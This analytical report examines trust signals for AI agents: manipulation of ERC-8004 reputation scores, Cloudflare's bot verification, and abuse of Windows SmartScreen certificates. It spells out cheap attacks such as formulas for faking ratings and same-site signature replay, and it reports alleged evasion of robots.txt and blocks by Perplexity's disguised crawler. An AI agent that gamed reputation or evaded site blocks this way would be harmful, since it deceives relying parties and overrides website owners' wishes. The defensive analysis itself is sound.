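Most of the 173,473 registrations are not working agents. On Ethereum, 53 per cent never had a link to a registration file, and 446 transactions created almost half of all the agents. The same description of a trading agent appears on 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. People rate these placeholders too, and on Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 agents with feedback had no registration file for a client to read.

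The registry stores no official score. A relying agent can query the contract for the average of an agent's feedback, but this average meets none of the four conditions that the researchers say it must meet to be usable as a trust signal.

The records must measure the same thing on the same scale, which the researchers call commensurability. But reviewers choose their own tags and units. In examples from SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* for developers, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenues of $560 are both recorded as 560, although a high number is bad for response time and good for revenue. On Base, 957 records use the value 1 to vouch for somebody. Averaging one of these with a top rating of 100 gives 50.5, so the endorsement nearly halves the score. Selecting a single tag does not solve the problem, because reviewers on Ethereum who used the tag "review" seem to have mixed five-point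 and hundred-point scales.

Robustness requires that a few hostile reviewers cannot move the score as they please. The contract accepts any value up to 10^38, positive or negative. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can bring the average to any target t with one record of

(n + 1) × t − n × m.

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. One record of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

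A relying agent can ignore values outside a normal range. Quicknode (2026), a company that runs a public website for browsing the registries, counts only values from 0 to 100 whose tags are on its own list. An attacker then has to submit several top ratings instead of one absurd one. If M is the highest rating that counts, the number needed is

k = n × (t − m) / (M − t), rounded up.

Suppose the translation agent has four ratings that average 80 and the purchasing agent requires an average of 90. The translator's owner can reach 90 by adding 4 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90) = 4 fake ratings of 100. If the purchasing agent requires 95 instead, the owner needs 12 fake ratings, which cost about three cents to record on Base. Among agents rated on a similar scale, the typical agent on each chain needed one more top rating to reach 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent needed five or fewer.

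Earlier drafts of the standard would have made some of these attacks harder. The draft that Ethereum published limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the rated agent to authorise each client's feedback with a signature, so a stranger could not have ruined an agent's score at will. An owner could still have authorised its own fake clients, a weakness noted in the draft, and could also have refused to sign for a client that seemed likely to complain. The contracts in use have neither the score limit nor the signature requirement.

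The third condition, groundedness, requires each record to reflect a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent. Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of the feedback on each chain has neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* checked whether reviewers on Base had just left the evidence out. It looked for any payment of the kind used by x402, a protocol agents use to pay for services over the web, and found one for only 6.2 per cent of reviewers. Those payments could have gone to any recipient, so the share who paid the agent they rated may be even smaller. The other reviewers may have used a free service or paid in some other way, so the missing payments don't prove that their reviews are false, but a relying agent has no way to tell which ones are true.

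The last condition is that manipulating a score should cost more than the attacker can gain by it. The median cost of moving an agent's score across a threshold of 90 was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. These figures include the fee for one feedback record but not the small transfer that funds a new wallet. The typical agent on Base with traceable income had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of the attack.

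That comparison uses past income as a stand-in for what an attacker could take, and the sums on both sides are tiny. The study doesn't show that anyone has lost money to a false score. But the contract doesn't make a fake rating more expensive when more depends on it, so the same few cents could help an agent win the $400 advance.

Agents registered on more than one chain offer another way to test whether scores measure how good an agent is. If they do, agents that score high on one chain should tend to score high on another. For the 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05). This is weaker evidence than the price of an attack, because almost all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

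### Reviewers with a common source of money

The researchers also estimated how much of the existing feedback comes from Sybil attacks. A new wallet can't pay its first transaction fee until someone sends it some of the chain's currency. The researchers recorded who first sent currency to each reviewer, traced these first transfers back to their origins, and grouped reviewers with the same origin. They linked groups on different chains if the same address had funded both.

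| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with such feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Removing feedback from suspicious reviewers mainly erases scores. On Base, 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents would have none left. A relying agent that filters out this feedback therefore faces the cold start problem with nearly every agent it meets, including those that are months old.

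The method can also flag honest reviewers. Many people get their first cryptocurrency by withdrawing it from an exchange, and an exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from the same wallet. Tracing first transfers would group all of them together. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* excludes smart contracts as first funders because they are often shared infrastructure, but it describes no step that removes the ordinary wallets from which exchanges commonly pay. A platform that sends new users a little currency for fees would also look like a single attacker.

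The payment data suggest that this worry is more than theoretical. On Base, 770 feedback records include a proof of payment, and the method flagged 713 of them. The researchers traced 669 of the 770 payment references to transactions. All but one of these paid into the escrow account of a single marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. At least 612 flagged records must therefore refer to a payment that took place. Colluding wallets could have paid one another through the marketplace or copied references to other people's payments. But genuine customers whose wallets were funded from one source would leave the same trace, and the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

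Flagged feedback also moved scores in opposite directions on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, for agents with both flagged and other feedback, the flagged records raised the typical score by 11.0 points, as one would expect from self-promotion. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered it by 9.1 points. Somebody may have been attacking rivals there, but a platform that scored agents automatically could have produced the same result.

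The largest groups show signs of coordination beyond shared funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same first funder wrote 21,863 records, 74 per cent of all feedback on the chain, and 6,295 of these arrived within 24 hours. Independent customers are very unlikely to behave like that. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets. Each gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of them made no transaction afterwards. The main method would have missed this group because the operator funded the wallets through a smart contract. The researchers found it only by looking at wallets funded this way separately.

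The study gives no error rate for its method and doesn't test it on reviewers known to be honest. The percentages in the first row of the table are therefore best read as the share of reviewers with a shared source of money, an unknown number of whom are fake. This uncertainty matters most on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers wrote less than half of the feedback. On BNB Smart Chain, a single group wrote most of the feedback, so even many mistakes about the smaller groups would barely change the result. The prices and the missing payment proofs don't depend on the method.

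### The standard's defences and six proposed repairs

The one rule the contract enforces against self-promotion is that an agent's owner or authorised operator cannot rate it. The owner can get around this by sending a little money to a new wallet and rating the agent from there.

Other protections depend on the reader. To get an average from the contract, a relying agent must list the reviewers whose feedback it wants to include, and the standard warns that an unfiltered average invites Sybil attacks. The researchers acknowledge that they measured a score the standard advises against using, but reply that the alternatives aren't ready. The standard leaves rating the reviewers to future services, and the researchers find that these don't exist yet. The purchasing agent could choose its own reviewers, but if none of them has ever hired the translator, it learns nothing about the translator.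 It could also select feedback by tag, which fails for the reasons already given, or rely on a score that someone else computes outside the blockchain. An outside service starts from the same feedback, so how it chooses reviewers matters more than how it calculates the score.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* makes six recommendations for the next version of the standard. The right-hand column lists difficulties that each would leave.

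| Recommendation | What it would leave |
|---|---|
| Define one test for whether an agent is live, and attach no reputation to inactive ones | A live agent may still cheat |
| Give every tag a unit, a range and a direction, and define one standard overall rating | False ratings fit the scale as well as true ones |
| Use a median or a trimmed average, limit values, and cap each reviewer's influence | Most agents have few ratings to outvote |
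| Require each record to refer to a verifiable payment or task, or at least label those that do | An owner can pay its own agent |
| Make influence cost more as more money depends on the score | Honest reviewers may have to pay too |
| Group reviewers by funder or attested identity, and cap each group's influence | Customers of one exchange may share one vote |

Better arithmetic does little by itself to prevent manipulation. A median is harder to manipulate than an average, because an attacker needs about half of all records to control it, while one extreme record can move an average anywhere. But rated agents have on average only 2.0 records on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain, so matching them one for one would still cost pennies. A cap per reviewer has a similar weakness unless it is also hard for an attacker to pose as several reviewers.

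The recommendations on payments and costs address the cause more directly, since they would turn an unsupported opinion into a record that a relying agent can partly check. An owner who pays its own agent gets most of the money back, so requiring proof of payment would add only fees and a period when the money is tied up. A deposit that the reviewer loses after a successful dispute would make a fake rating more expensive, if someone can establish that the review was false. The researchers have not built or tested any of these changes, and they leave open how the changes would affect new agents. *AgentValve* leaves the scores as they are but limits how much a buyer can lose.

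### The three rules without a validation signal

When the study's data ended, the Validation Registry existed only on test networks, where developers try out contracts with currency that has no value. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) reported in late April that a working group was still settling how hardware attestations should work. Quicknode's *Indexer status* showed the registry as "not deployed" on all 15 main networks it listed.

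Later sources don't record a launch of the validation registry either. 0G Labs (2026) announced that the official list of contracts had added its network in June, but the main-network entries were only for identity and reputation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* still describes the validation registry as pending on the three chains it covers. Its text was revised in September or later, since it lists AI models from that month among its writing aids, but the description may simply repeat the earlier finding.

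The purchasing agent therefore has a reputation score r for some agents and no verification result v for any. If it requires both and treats a missing result as a failure, it admits no agents. That protects the advance and the shipping records, but the firm gets no translation.

It could fill the gap with something it can check in the registries, such as whether an agent declares a service and has a valid file, though a valid file shows only that the owner filled in a form correctly. If it also ignored flagged reviewers and required at least one remaining piece of feedback, 192 agents would qualify on Ethereum, 72 on BNB Smart Chain and 967 on Base, based on the study's figures. That is 1,231 of 173,473, or 0.7 per cent, and requiring the feedback to be good could lower the count further.

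Under the "either" rule, only one signal can pass, so the rule becomes reputation alone. Reputation alone was never the best rule in the constructed example, even though malicious agents passed the reputation test only 20 per cent of the time. When a passing score costs a few cents, all of them can pass. Of the 10,000 agents in the example, the firm would then admit 7,600 honest ones and all 500 malicious ones, and refuse 1,900 honest ones. It would do better to ignore the rating and admit every agent if a fraud costs less than 19 times the gain from an honest job, and none if it costs more.

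The result of a weighted rule depends on a choice its designer may not notice making. In this example, the weights are again 0.6 for reputation and 0.4 for verification, with a threshold of 0.7.

| How the rule treats the missing result | Total | Rating the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | 0.6 × r | None is high enough |
| Assumes a middling 0.5 | 0.6 × r + 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Leaves it out and gives reputation the full weight | r | 0.70 |

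With the same weights and threshold, the firm either turns everyone away or pays anybody who has bought a few ratings, depending on how its programmer handles missing values. Setting them to zero gives the conjunctive result, while averaging whatever is available gives the disjunctive one. Assuming 0.5 as a compromise gives every agent credit for a check that nobody carried out.

The gap also defeats the principle of matching security to the value at risk. A relying agent that follows this principle has weak evidence for ordering a pizza and none in the registries for a medical diagnosis. It can refuse high-stakes work or look for proof elsewhere, but it may be tempted to use reputation for both tasks.

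Some builders already make the trust decision outside the registries. In the Ethereum Magicians forum thread *ERC-8004*, the developers of OmniClaw, a payment tool, report that they use the standard to learn who an agent is and how others rate it. A separate program, which the paying agent cannot bypass, then enforces spending limits and a list of approved recipients. This is the developers' own account, and they give no figures on errors or losses.

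A working Validation Registry would end the blanket refusals under "both", but readers would need to interpret its scores as carefully as the ratings. In another part of the *ERC-8004* thread, a developer describes a validator whose score, such as 78, is an opinion on whether an agent should take a proposed action. A successful cryptographic check would put 100 in the same field. The standard lets a reader average such results, which would combine an opinion with a proof. The developer suggests labelling each result with the kind of check used, so that a relying agent could accept proofs and disregard opinions.

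The two signals may not be independent either. In the *ERC-8004* thread, the developers of AgentChain, a service that settles disputes over computing jobs, describe a contract they put on a test network. When a dispute ends, the contract writes the outcome to the Validation Registry and posts it as feedback in the Reputation Registry. An agent that wins one dispute gets a good mark in both registries, and a relying agent that requires both marks would count the same event twice. The result also comes at least 24 hours after a challenge period begins, so it can inform the decision about the next advance but not the current one.

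## Cloudflare's rules for web bots: verified identity or a good score

Unlike the ERC-8004 registries, which leave every reader to devise a rule, Cloudflare supplies both the signals and ready-made rules. Its network filters requests to more than 20 per cent of web domains, according to Lee and Becker in *Your site, your rules*.

The relying party is now a website. Suppose the translation agent needs tariff codes from a trade publisher that uses Cloudflare. The publisher wants to serve importers and perhaps their agents, but keep out programs that copy its whole database or try stolen passwords. For each request, Cloudflare can give the publisher a bot score and indicate whether the visitor is a verified bot.

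### What the bot score estimates

Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a scale from 1 to 99. A score of 1 means the company is quite certain a program sent the request, and 99 means it is quite certain a person did. Requests scoring from 2 to 29 are considered likely automated, and those scoring 30 or higher, likely human.

Several detection engines produce the score. One compares each request with a database of known malicious patterns and gives a score of 1 when the traffic is very likely automated. Most other scores come from a machine-learning model that uses technical details of the request, browser and session to predict whether the visitor is human. One measure of humanness is whether the visitor would solve a challenge, a test meant to admit people and block programs.

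The score therefore classifies a visitor as a person or a program and reflects little of its record. An agent with years of faultless service still scores low if it is recognisably a program, while a person who commits fraud by hand could score 99. According to Lee in *The age of agents*, Cloudflare's own remote browser always gets a 1, even though it signs its requests.

The score reflects some past conduct. The database of malicious patterns draws on earlier traffic, and Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) describes a tool that updates scores as a visitor's behaviour changes during a session. But clients do not report how a job went, and the score does not build up a lasting record for a named agent, so it is at best loosely similar to a reputation score.

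### Verified bots and signed agents

A useful bot needs another way in, because it will usually score low. To be a verified bot it must meet two requirements, which Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets out:

- It identifies itself honestly, through a cryptographic signature, a published list of network addresses with a stable name, or a lookup that leads from its address to its operator's domain.
- It behaves acceptably. It obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website states what crawlers may fetch, it keeps to a reasonable rate of requests, and Cloudflare has not observed it evading owners' wishes or attacking sites.

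The second requirement is closer to a reputation than the bot score is, since it concerns what a known bot has done.

In August 2025, Cloudflare added a separate class for signed agents. Unlike a search crawler, which works for the company that runs it, a browsing agent works for whoever gave it a task, and its hosting platform may have thousands of such users. The first members of the class were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the remote browsers of Browserbase and Anchor Browser. On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare merged the class into its verified bots. It also began to label each bot as direct if only its operator can send requests with it, or intermediary if many different users can.

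### One signed request

Signed agents use Web Bot Auth, a method for attaching a cryptographic signature to a web request. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* describes how to set this up. The translation agent's operator generates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key in a directory on its own domain. The operator also signs the directory, so that nobody else can copy it and register the copy, and then submits the directory's address to Cloudflare for approval.

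After approval, a visit to the publisher's site goes like this:

1. The agent adds a Signature-Agent header, a line in the request that points to the operator's key directory.
2. It adds a Signature-Input header, which lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover. In Cloudflare's example, these are the website's domain and the Signature-Agent header. The same line identifies the key and gives the times at which the signature was created and expires.
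3. The agent signs all this with its private key and puts the result in a Signature header.
4. Cloudflare finds the registered public key, checks the signature and the expiry time, and marks the request as coming from a verified bot.
5. The publisher's rules read that mark and decide what to do with the request.

A correct signature does not verify a bot if the key is unregistered, so an attacker gains nothing by generating a thousand keys. The signature also covers the website's domain, so nobody can reuse it on another website.

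Reuse on the same website is harder to rule out. Cloudflare recommends including a one-time number but does not check it. It relies on short expiry times and considers a minute often enough, yet its example request stays valid for an hour. That example also leaves the page address and the content unsigned, so anyone who obtained the headers could attach them to a request for a different page on the same site until they expired. In the terms of Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, the signature matches the agent but not the request. This matters little for a public tariff table, but an operator would have reason to sign more of the request when making a purchase.

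### Why the example rule is disjunctive

Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* gives website owners a rule for pages that people open in a browser:

score below 30 ∧ not verified → block

Elsewhere, Cloudflare uses the same condition to challenge visitors from chosen networks instead of blocking them. The "and" in the rule joins the conditions for stopping a request, so either a verified identity or a good score is enough for the rule to let a request through.

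The rule stops a request when it scores below 30 and does not come from a verified bot. A request therefore passes if it has a good score (30 or more) or comes from a verified bot.

| Score of 30 or more | Verified | Who this could be | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A person, or a program that imitates one well | Passes |
| No | Yes | A search crawler or a signed agent | Passes |
| Yes | Yes | A verified bot that happens to score high | Passes |
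| No | No | A crude scraper, or an honest agent that is not on the list | Blocked |

A conjunctive rule would be useless here because almost no visitor would pass both tests. People don't sign their requests, and honest bots get poor scores because they look like bots. Cloudflare has a better reason to accept either signal than there was in the payment example, because its two signals mostly serve different visitors, while the rating and the attestation were both signals about the honesty of the same agents.

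As with any rule that accepts either of two qualifications, an attacker can choose the easier one, and a program that imitates a person well enough doesn't need a verified identity. A translation agent that openly declares itself but isn't yet on Cloudflare's list will score low and won't get through, so its openness works against it until Cloudflare approves it.

*Challenge bad bots* also recommends three rules, applied in order. The first lets verified bots skip all remaining custom rules, the second blocks visitors with a score of 1, and the third challenges those with scores from 2 to 29. Solving the challenge gives this last group another way in.

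The single rule and the set of three rules treat a missing score differently. Cloudflare records a missing score as 0. Read literally, the single rule blocks the request unless the bot is verified, because 0 is below 30. The three rules let it through, because 0 is neither 1 nor between 2 and 29. Cloudflare expects missing scores mainly for its own internal requests and for redirected ones, so the difference may affect few real visitors.

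Lee and Becker explain that since July 2026, Cloudflare has no longer treated verified bots as allowed by default. Websites now allow or block them by what they do, such as search, acting for a user, or collecting data to train models. On sites that use these settings, a bot taking the verified route needs both V and an allowed purpose. Lee and Becker also announced that from 15 September, new domains would by default block user-directed agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements. If the trade publisher's pages carry advertisements and it keeps that default, it will block the translation agent even if the agent has a valid signature.

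### Two tests at entry, one at each visit

Admission to the verified list is conjunctive. With I for a provable identity and C for acceptable conduct, a bot is verified only if I ∧ C, so the rule for a single request amounts to

G ∨ (I ∧ C).

However, I and C are not equally up to date. A bot proves its identity with a signature at every visit, but the request doesn't show how the bot has behaved since Cloudflare admitted it. The website therefore depends on Cloudflare to notice misconduct and withdraw the status. Until Cloudflare does so, a bot that has started misbehaving still passes because of its earlier good conduct.

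Improving the bot score doesn't help a website stop a verified bot that has turned bad. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* (August 2026) argues for moving from checks at a single moment to continuous evaluation of behaviour. But under G ∨ V, a bot whose V is still true gets through however low its score falls. To catch it, the website would also have to require verified bots to pass a check of their current conduct.

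For entry, Cloudflare requires that it has not observed a bot evading or attacking anyone, so a bot with no history meets this requirement automatically. An earlier version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, which created a cold start problem for new bots. The current page on verified bots lists no such minimum.

Cloudflare has also automated part of the review, because yearly submissions have grown about sevenfold since 2023. Laxman writes in *BotBase for Operators* that the system looks for duplicates, checks whether the bot's name is specific enough, and confirms that the bot can be identified by the method it claims. If the bot passes, Cloudflare can add it to the directory immediately. These checks test identity, and Laxman describes no automated test of conduct. A listed bot isn't necessarily verified, but fast admission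 would make later monitoring more important.

### The removal of Perplexity

On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare announced that it had removed Perplexity, a company whose AI system answers questions from web pages, from its verified bots. Corral, Singhal and colleagues report in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Cloudflare investigated after customers complained that Perplexity could still obtain their content. These customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers.

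Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. It gave each one a robots.txt file barring all automated access and added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers about their contents.

According to Corral and colleagues, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests followed from a program posing as Chrome on a Mac. The program used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched addresses and networks when blocked. They estimated that it made 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million a day from the declared crawler. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read robots.txt and stopped, and it also stopped at a block page when robots.txt didn't restrict it.

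Perplexity rejected the findings. According to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*, Perplexity argued that a modern assistant visits a page to answer a particular user's question, and that Cloudflare's systems can't tell such an assistant from a threat. It also said Cloudflare had mistaken up to 6 million daily requests from Browserbase for Perplexity's. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* describes the source of the alleged mix-up as a third-party service that Perplexity used.

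These are separate defences. People reasonably disagree about whether robots.txt should bind an assistant that fetches one page for one person, and Cloudflare's test doesn't settle this, because Cloudflare was itself a user asking questions. But acting for a user doesn't explain why a program would pose as Chrome after a block. The Browserbase claim is a better answer to that charge, at least for the volume of traffic. Corral and colleagues say only that they identified the crawler through machine learning and network signals, so an outsider can't check who sent the requests. Perplexity's answers about the new domains are harder to explain away, because it described the sites' content even though they were unindexed.

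If Cloudflare is right, Perplexity kept its verified status while evading blocks, and lost it only after customers complained and Cloudflare investigated. Cloudflare doesn't say in its announcement how long that took. But the status covered only the declared crawler. Corral and colleagues say the disguised requests scored as automated and failed challenges, so they met neither condition in G ∨ V, and a website with the example rule would already have stopped them.

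Removal therefore did little to filter out the disguised traffic. It penalized the 20 to 25 million openly declared requests, which sites with the example rule would then have blocked. In Hazard and Singh's terms, this is sanctioning. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth", but it deters only as long as Cloudflare can detect bots that hide. If hiding works, operators without trusted status do better by staying anonymous, whether they lost the status or never sought it. Browserbase's *Billions of agents, one internet* similarly argues, from the operators' side, that agents will identify themselves only if doing so does not bring indiscriminate harm.

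Cloudflare investigated the case, judged it and imposed the penalty. It also sells protection against bots and runs a marketplace in which crawlers pay for access, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. That interest is a reason to want an independent review, though it doesn't make Cloudflare's evidence wrong. In July 2026, eleven months after the removal, Cloudflare still named Perplexity-User as an example in its older list of verified categories. The entry could be outdated, or Perplexity could have regained its status, and a website owner can't tell which from the page.

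### Adoption and the gatekeeper objection

Other companies have taken up Web Bot Auth. Elimelech, in *web-bot-auth*, reported in May 2026 that the hosting company Vercel accepts it to verify bots, and that Amazon's web firewall has supported it since November 2025 and allows verified agents by default. Sample code in Edge's *Verified Agents*, from another provider, is like Cloudflare's rule in accepting either verification or a good score. It first checks for a verified agent, then allows any other visitor with a score of at least 40 and blocks the rest.

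Wider adoption makes the problem of intermediaries more pressing. Notte, which provides browser sessions for agents, is on Cloudflare's verified list, so its customers' sessions can carry its identity. The signature shows a website which platform sent the request, but not whether the customer behind it is honest. The platform holds the good record, and a dishonest customer can benefit from it. If the platform loses its status, its honest customers lose access too.

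Cloudflare is trying two remedies. One is an experimental header in which an intermediary names the operator it is acting for, though the header is only as reliable as the intermediary that writes it. The other, which Cloudflare has worked on with Amazon's AgentCore, gives a platform's customers their own keys so that a website can recognise individual agents instead of one large platform. It still doesn't identify the agents' users.

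Critics have objected since 2025 that the system gives one company too much control. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* describes a central, curated programme. Operators must apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and they may be dropped from the list if they later send too little. The article accepts that this is quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but calls it gatekeeping for the wider web. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* discusses crawler blocking in general, and warns that large companies will buy access while researchers and small start-ups lose it.

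The technical standard lets any website check a signature against a published key, and Cloudflare will switch off its own verification for customers who want to do this themselves. Cloudflare has also proposed registries of agents' keys that other people could curate. But Cloudflare's choices still affect which agents pass verification. The standard still consists of drafts, and Cloudflare rejects signatures that use a header format from later versions, so an agent that follows a newer draft can fail verification on a large part of the web.

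Open registries would also decentralise only the identity half of the admission test. Anyone can verify who holds a key, but judging conduct requires data on traffic across many websites, which few companies have. A website that stops using Cloudflare's list must find another service to judge conduct or monitor its visitors itself. Prosopo (2026), which sells bot detection and so has an interest in the argument, similarly describes identity as "a single fact" and trust as "ongoing".

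Until 28 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026), an operator who submitted a bot for verification could wait indefinitely with no record of what had happened, and had to email support for an answer. Operators can now see the status of a submission and the reason for a rejection, then correct it and apply again. Laxman describes no comparable procedure for a bot that has lost its verified status, as Perplexity's did.

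Lee and Becker also concede that their system of trust may not reach beyond users who can accept being identifiable, and that small sources of traffic need privacy. A person who runs a private agent at home may have good reasons not to register it with anybody, but under the example rule, that agent then gets in only if it looks human.

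## Windows SmartScreen: a certificate accepted in place of a record

Cloudflare's example rule accepts either a verified identity or a good score. Microsoft had a similar rule for programs and later withdrew it. SmartScreen, a service built into Windows, has for more than a decade determined whether people see a warning when they open a downloaded program. It combines two signals: the program's record on other people's computers, which is a kind of reputation, and its publisher's signing certificate, which is verification evidence. Programs are not agents, but SmartScreen has run long enough to show how such a rule burdens honest newcomers and what attackers will pay to get around it.

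### A record for the file and one for the publisher

Browsers mark the files they download. When somebody opens a marked program, Windows sends SmartScreen the file's hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents) and details of any valid signature. *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (Lawrence, 2024) describes three possible verdicts. Programs known to be good start without a prompt, those known to be malicious are blocked, and unknown ones trigger a warning that the user can usually dismiss. Lawrence works on Microsoft's security software but writes in a personal capacity.

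Microsoft's antivirus software tracks billions of files across its customers' computers, including how common each one is and whether anything suggests it is malicious, without anyone rating the programs. A program earns a good record as more people install it without trouble, so faking that record requires installations, whereas a false rating in ERC-8004 costs only a few cents.

Both the file and the certificate can have a record. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash, so an unsigned program has no record after each update. A developer can sign many programs with one certificate over several years, and new programs can benefit from the record of earlier ones. Lawrence therefore advises developers to sign everything with one certificate and to keep the same name and location details when they renew it.

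Even a well-known program can lose the benefit of both records. Adobe puts different data into each copy of its Acrobat installer, in a part of the file where Windows normally allows additions. Some computers have a stricter setting that treats such a file as unsigned. On one of them, Lawrence writes, the installer had no usable certificate and a hash that no other copy shared, so Windows warned that the program was uncommon and its publisher unknown.

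A new developer has no record of either kind, so the cold start problem arises again here. Microsoft's *SmartScreen reputation*, a guide for developers, gives no exact threshold but says that earning a record can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installations. Until then, the warning deters some people from installing the software, which slows the developer's progress toward a record.

### From replacing a record to carrying one

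Publishers buy their certificates from certificate authorities, companies that check publishers' identities. An extended validation (EV) certificate requires a stricter identity check than a standard one. When EV certificates for software arrived in 2012, they also required the publisher to sign with a hardware device, which makes the signing key harder to steal.

In August 2012, Microsoft announced that a program signed with an EV certificate could establish a reputation immediately, even if neither the file nor its publisher had one yet. The certificate in effect supplied a starting value for reputation, as credentials do in some proposals for agents. Microsoft would keep monitoring these programs, and if one proved to be malware, both the file and the certificate would lose their reputation.

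Let F mean that the file has a good record, P that its certificate has one, and E that the certificate is an EV certificate. For programs not known to be malicious, Windows showed no warning if

F ∨ P ∨ E.

This rule is disjunctive, because E is verification evidence and could replace either record. Without the exemption, the rule is roughly

F ∨ P.

A certificate alone is no longer enough, but a publisher still needs one to build up P.

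| Program not known to be malicious | With the exemption | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No signature, no record | Warning | Warning |
| Standard certificate, no record | Warning | Warning |
| EV certificate, no record | No warning | Warning |
| File with a good record | No warning | No warning |
| New file, certificate with a good record | No warning | Often no warning |

An earlier version of Microsoft's *SmartScreen reputation* also described the current rule as a conjunction in which "both signals are required": a trusted publisher and a file with its own download history. Under that rule, an unsigned file would always trigger the warning because it has no publisher reputation, but Microsoft and Lawrence agree that unsigned files can earn a good record. The current version drops that statement and says that a trusted certificate can "potentially" spare a new file the warning. F ∨ P fits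 this wording better, though only approximately, because Microsoft doesn't publish how it reaches its verdicts.

Accounts of when the exemption ended also conflict. Microsoft's *Program Requirements*, the rules for certificate authorities, ended recognition of EV certificates for software in February 2024 and provided for their identifiers to be removed starting that August. The earlier version of the SmartScreen guide says the exemption ended in 2024, while the current one gives no year. Lawrence says it ended around 2019 and had already said so in a May 2024 post, *Authenticode in 2024*.

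Many publishers noticed no change at either date. Jeffery, whose company ToDesktop packages apps for other developers, writes in *Windows Apps PSA* that most saw no effect in 2024 and that warnings about EV-signed programs had increased only recently, in 2026. Established publishers may have kept P when they lost E, so only newcomers noticed the change at first. That would fit all these accounts, but none of them confirms it.

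Abuse may not have been the reason for the change. Certificate authorities and software companies discuss their common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. According to its *2024-04-04 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2024), Microsoft's representative said the company wanted to keep things simple for developers and was weighing the rigour of EV checks against the effort they demanded of organisations worldwide. The minutes do not mention malware in this discussion.

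### What the exemption cost an attacker

Criminals had been buying certificates for years by then. Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, searched 28 forums and several other marketplaces and found four leading sellers. They only observed and bought nothing. Sellers advertised certificates as a way past SmartScreen, at these asking prices in about 2017:

| Certificate | Asking price |
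|---|---|
| Standard, no record | $350–500 |
| Standard, with a SmartScreen record already built | $800 |
| EV | $2,500–3,000 |

At these prices, the cheapest way past SmartScreen was to buy a certificate that already had a record, rather than an EV certificate. If the offer was genuine, removing the EV exemption would not have raised the lowest price of avoiding a warning, because F ∨ P still accepts a certificate with a purchased record. But only one seller listed such certificates at a fixed price, and the researchers did not test whether they worked.

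Kozák and colleagues also checked the stock of one online shop every five minutes for 104 days. They inferred 41 sales, worth $16,150 in total, all of standard certificates. The figures therefore show steady demand for signatures but not how often attackers bought the exemption.

To see where abused certificates came from, the researchers collected 14,221 samples of malware with valid signatures, made with 1,163 certificates. For 603 of these certificates, trusted timestamps showed when they were used to sign malware. About 45 per cent of the 603 were used this way within a month of being issued. Thieves would probably steal certificates at any point in their lifetime, so this suggests that many buyers got certificates newly issued by a certificate authority rather than stolen ones. An earlier study of malware from 2003 to 2014 had found mostly stolen certificates.

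Five certificates in the malware samples matched the shop's stock in issuer, country and date. The researchers put the probability of all five dates matching by chance at 0.0005 per cent. The certificates named young British companies, some registered only about a month earlier. The companies may have been shells, or real businesses that somebody impersonated. Either way, the certificate authority had issued certificates in the names of registered companies without establishing that the people requesting them were honest.

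### Malware signed through Microsoft's own service

In a more recent case, criminals abused Artifact Signing, a Microsoft service that checks a developer's identity and issues certificates that last only a few days. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that obtained more than 1,000 certificates from the service, very probably with stolen American and Canadian identities. The group charged other criminals $5,000 to $9,000 to sign their malware, and those who paid more got faster access. In 2017, Kozák and colleagues had looked for criminal services that signed malware for customers and found none.

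Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) dates the start of the operation to May 2025 and reports thousands of infected machines and millions of dollars in proceeds. Microsoft revoked the certificates and, in May 2026, seized the group's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down 'Fox Tempest' cybercrime service*, the company said Windows "initially recognized the malware as legitimate software" because of its signature.

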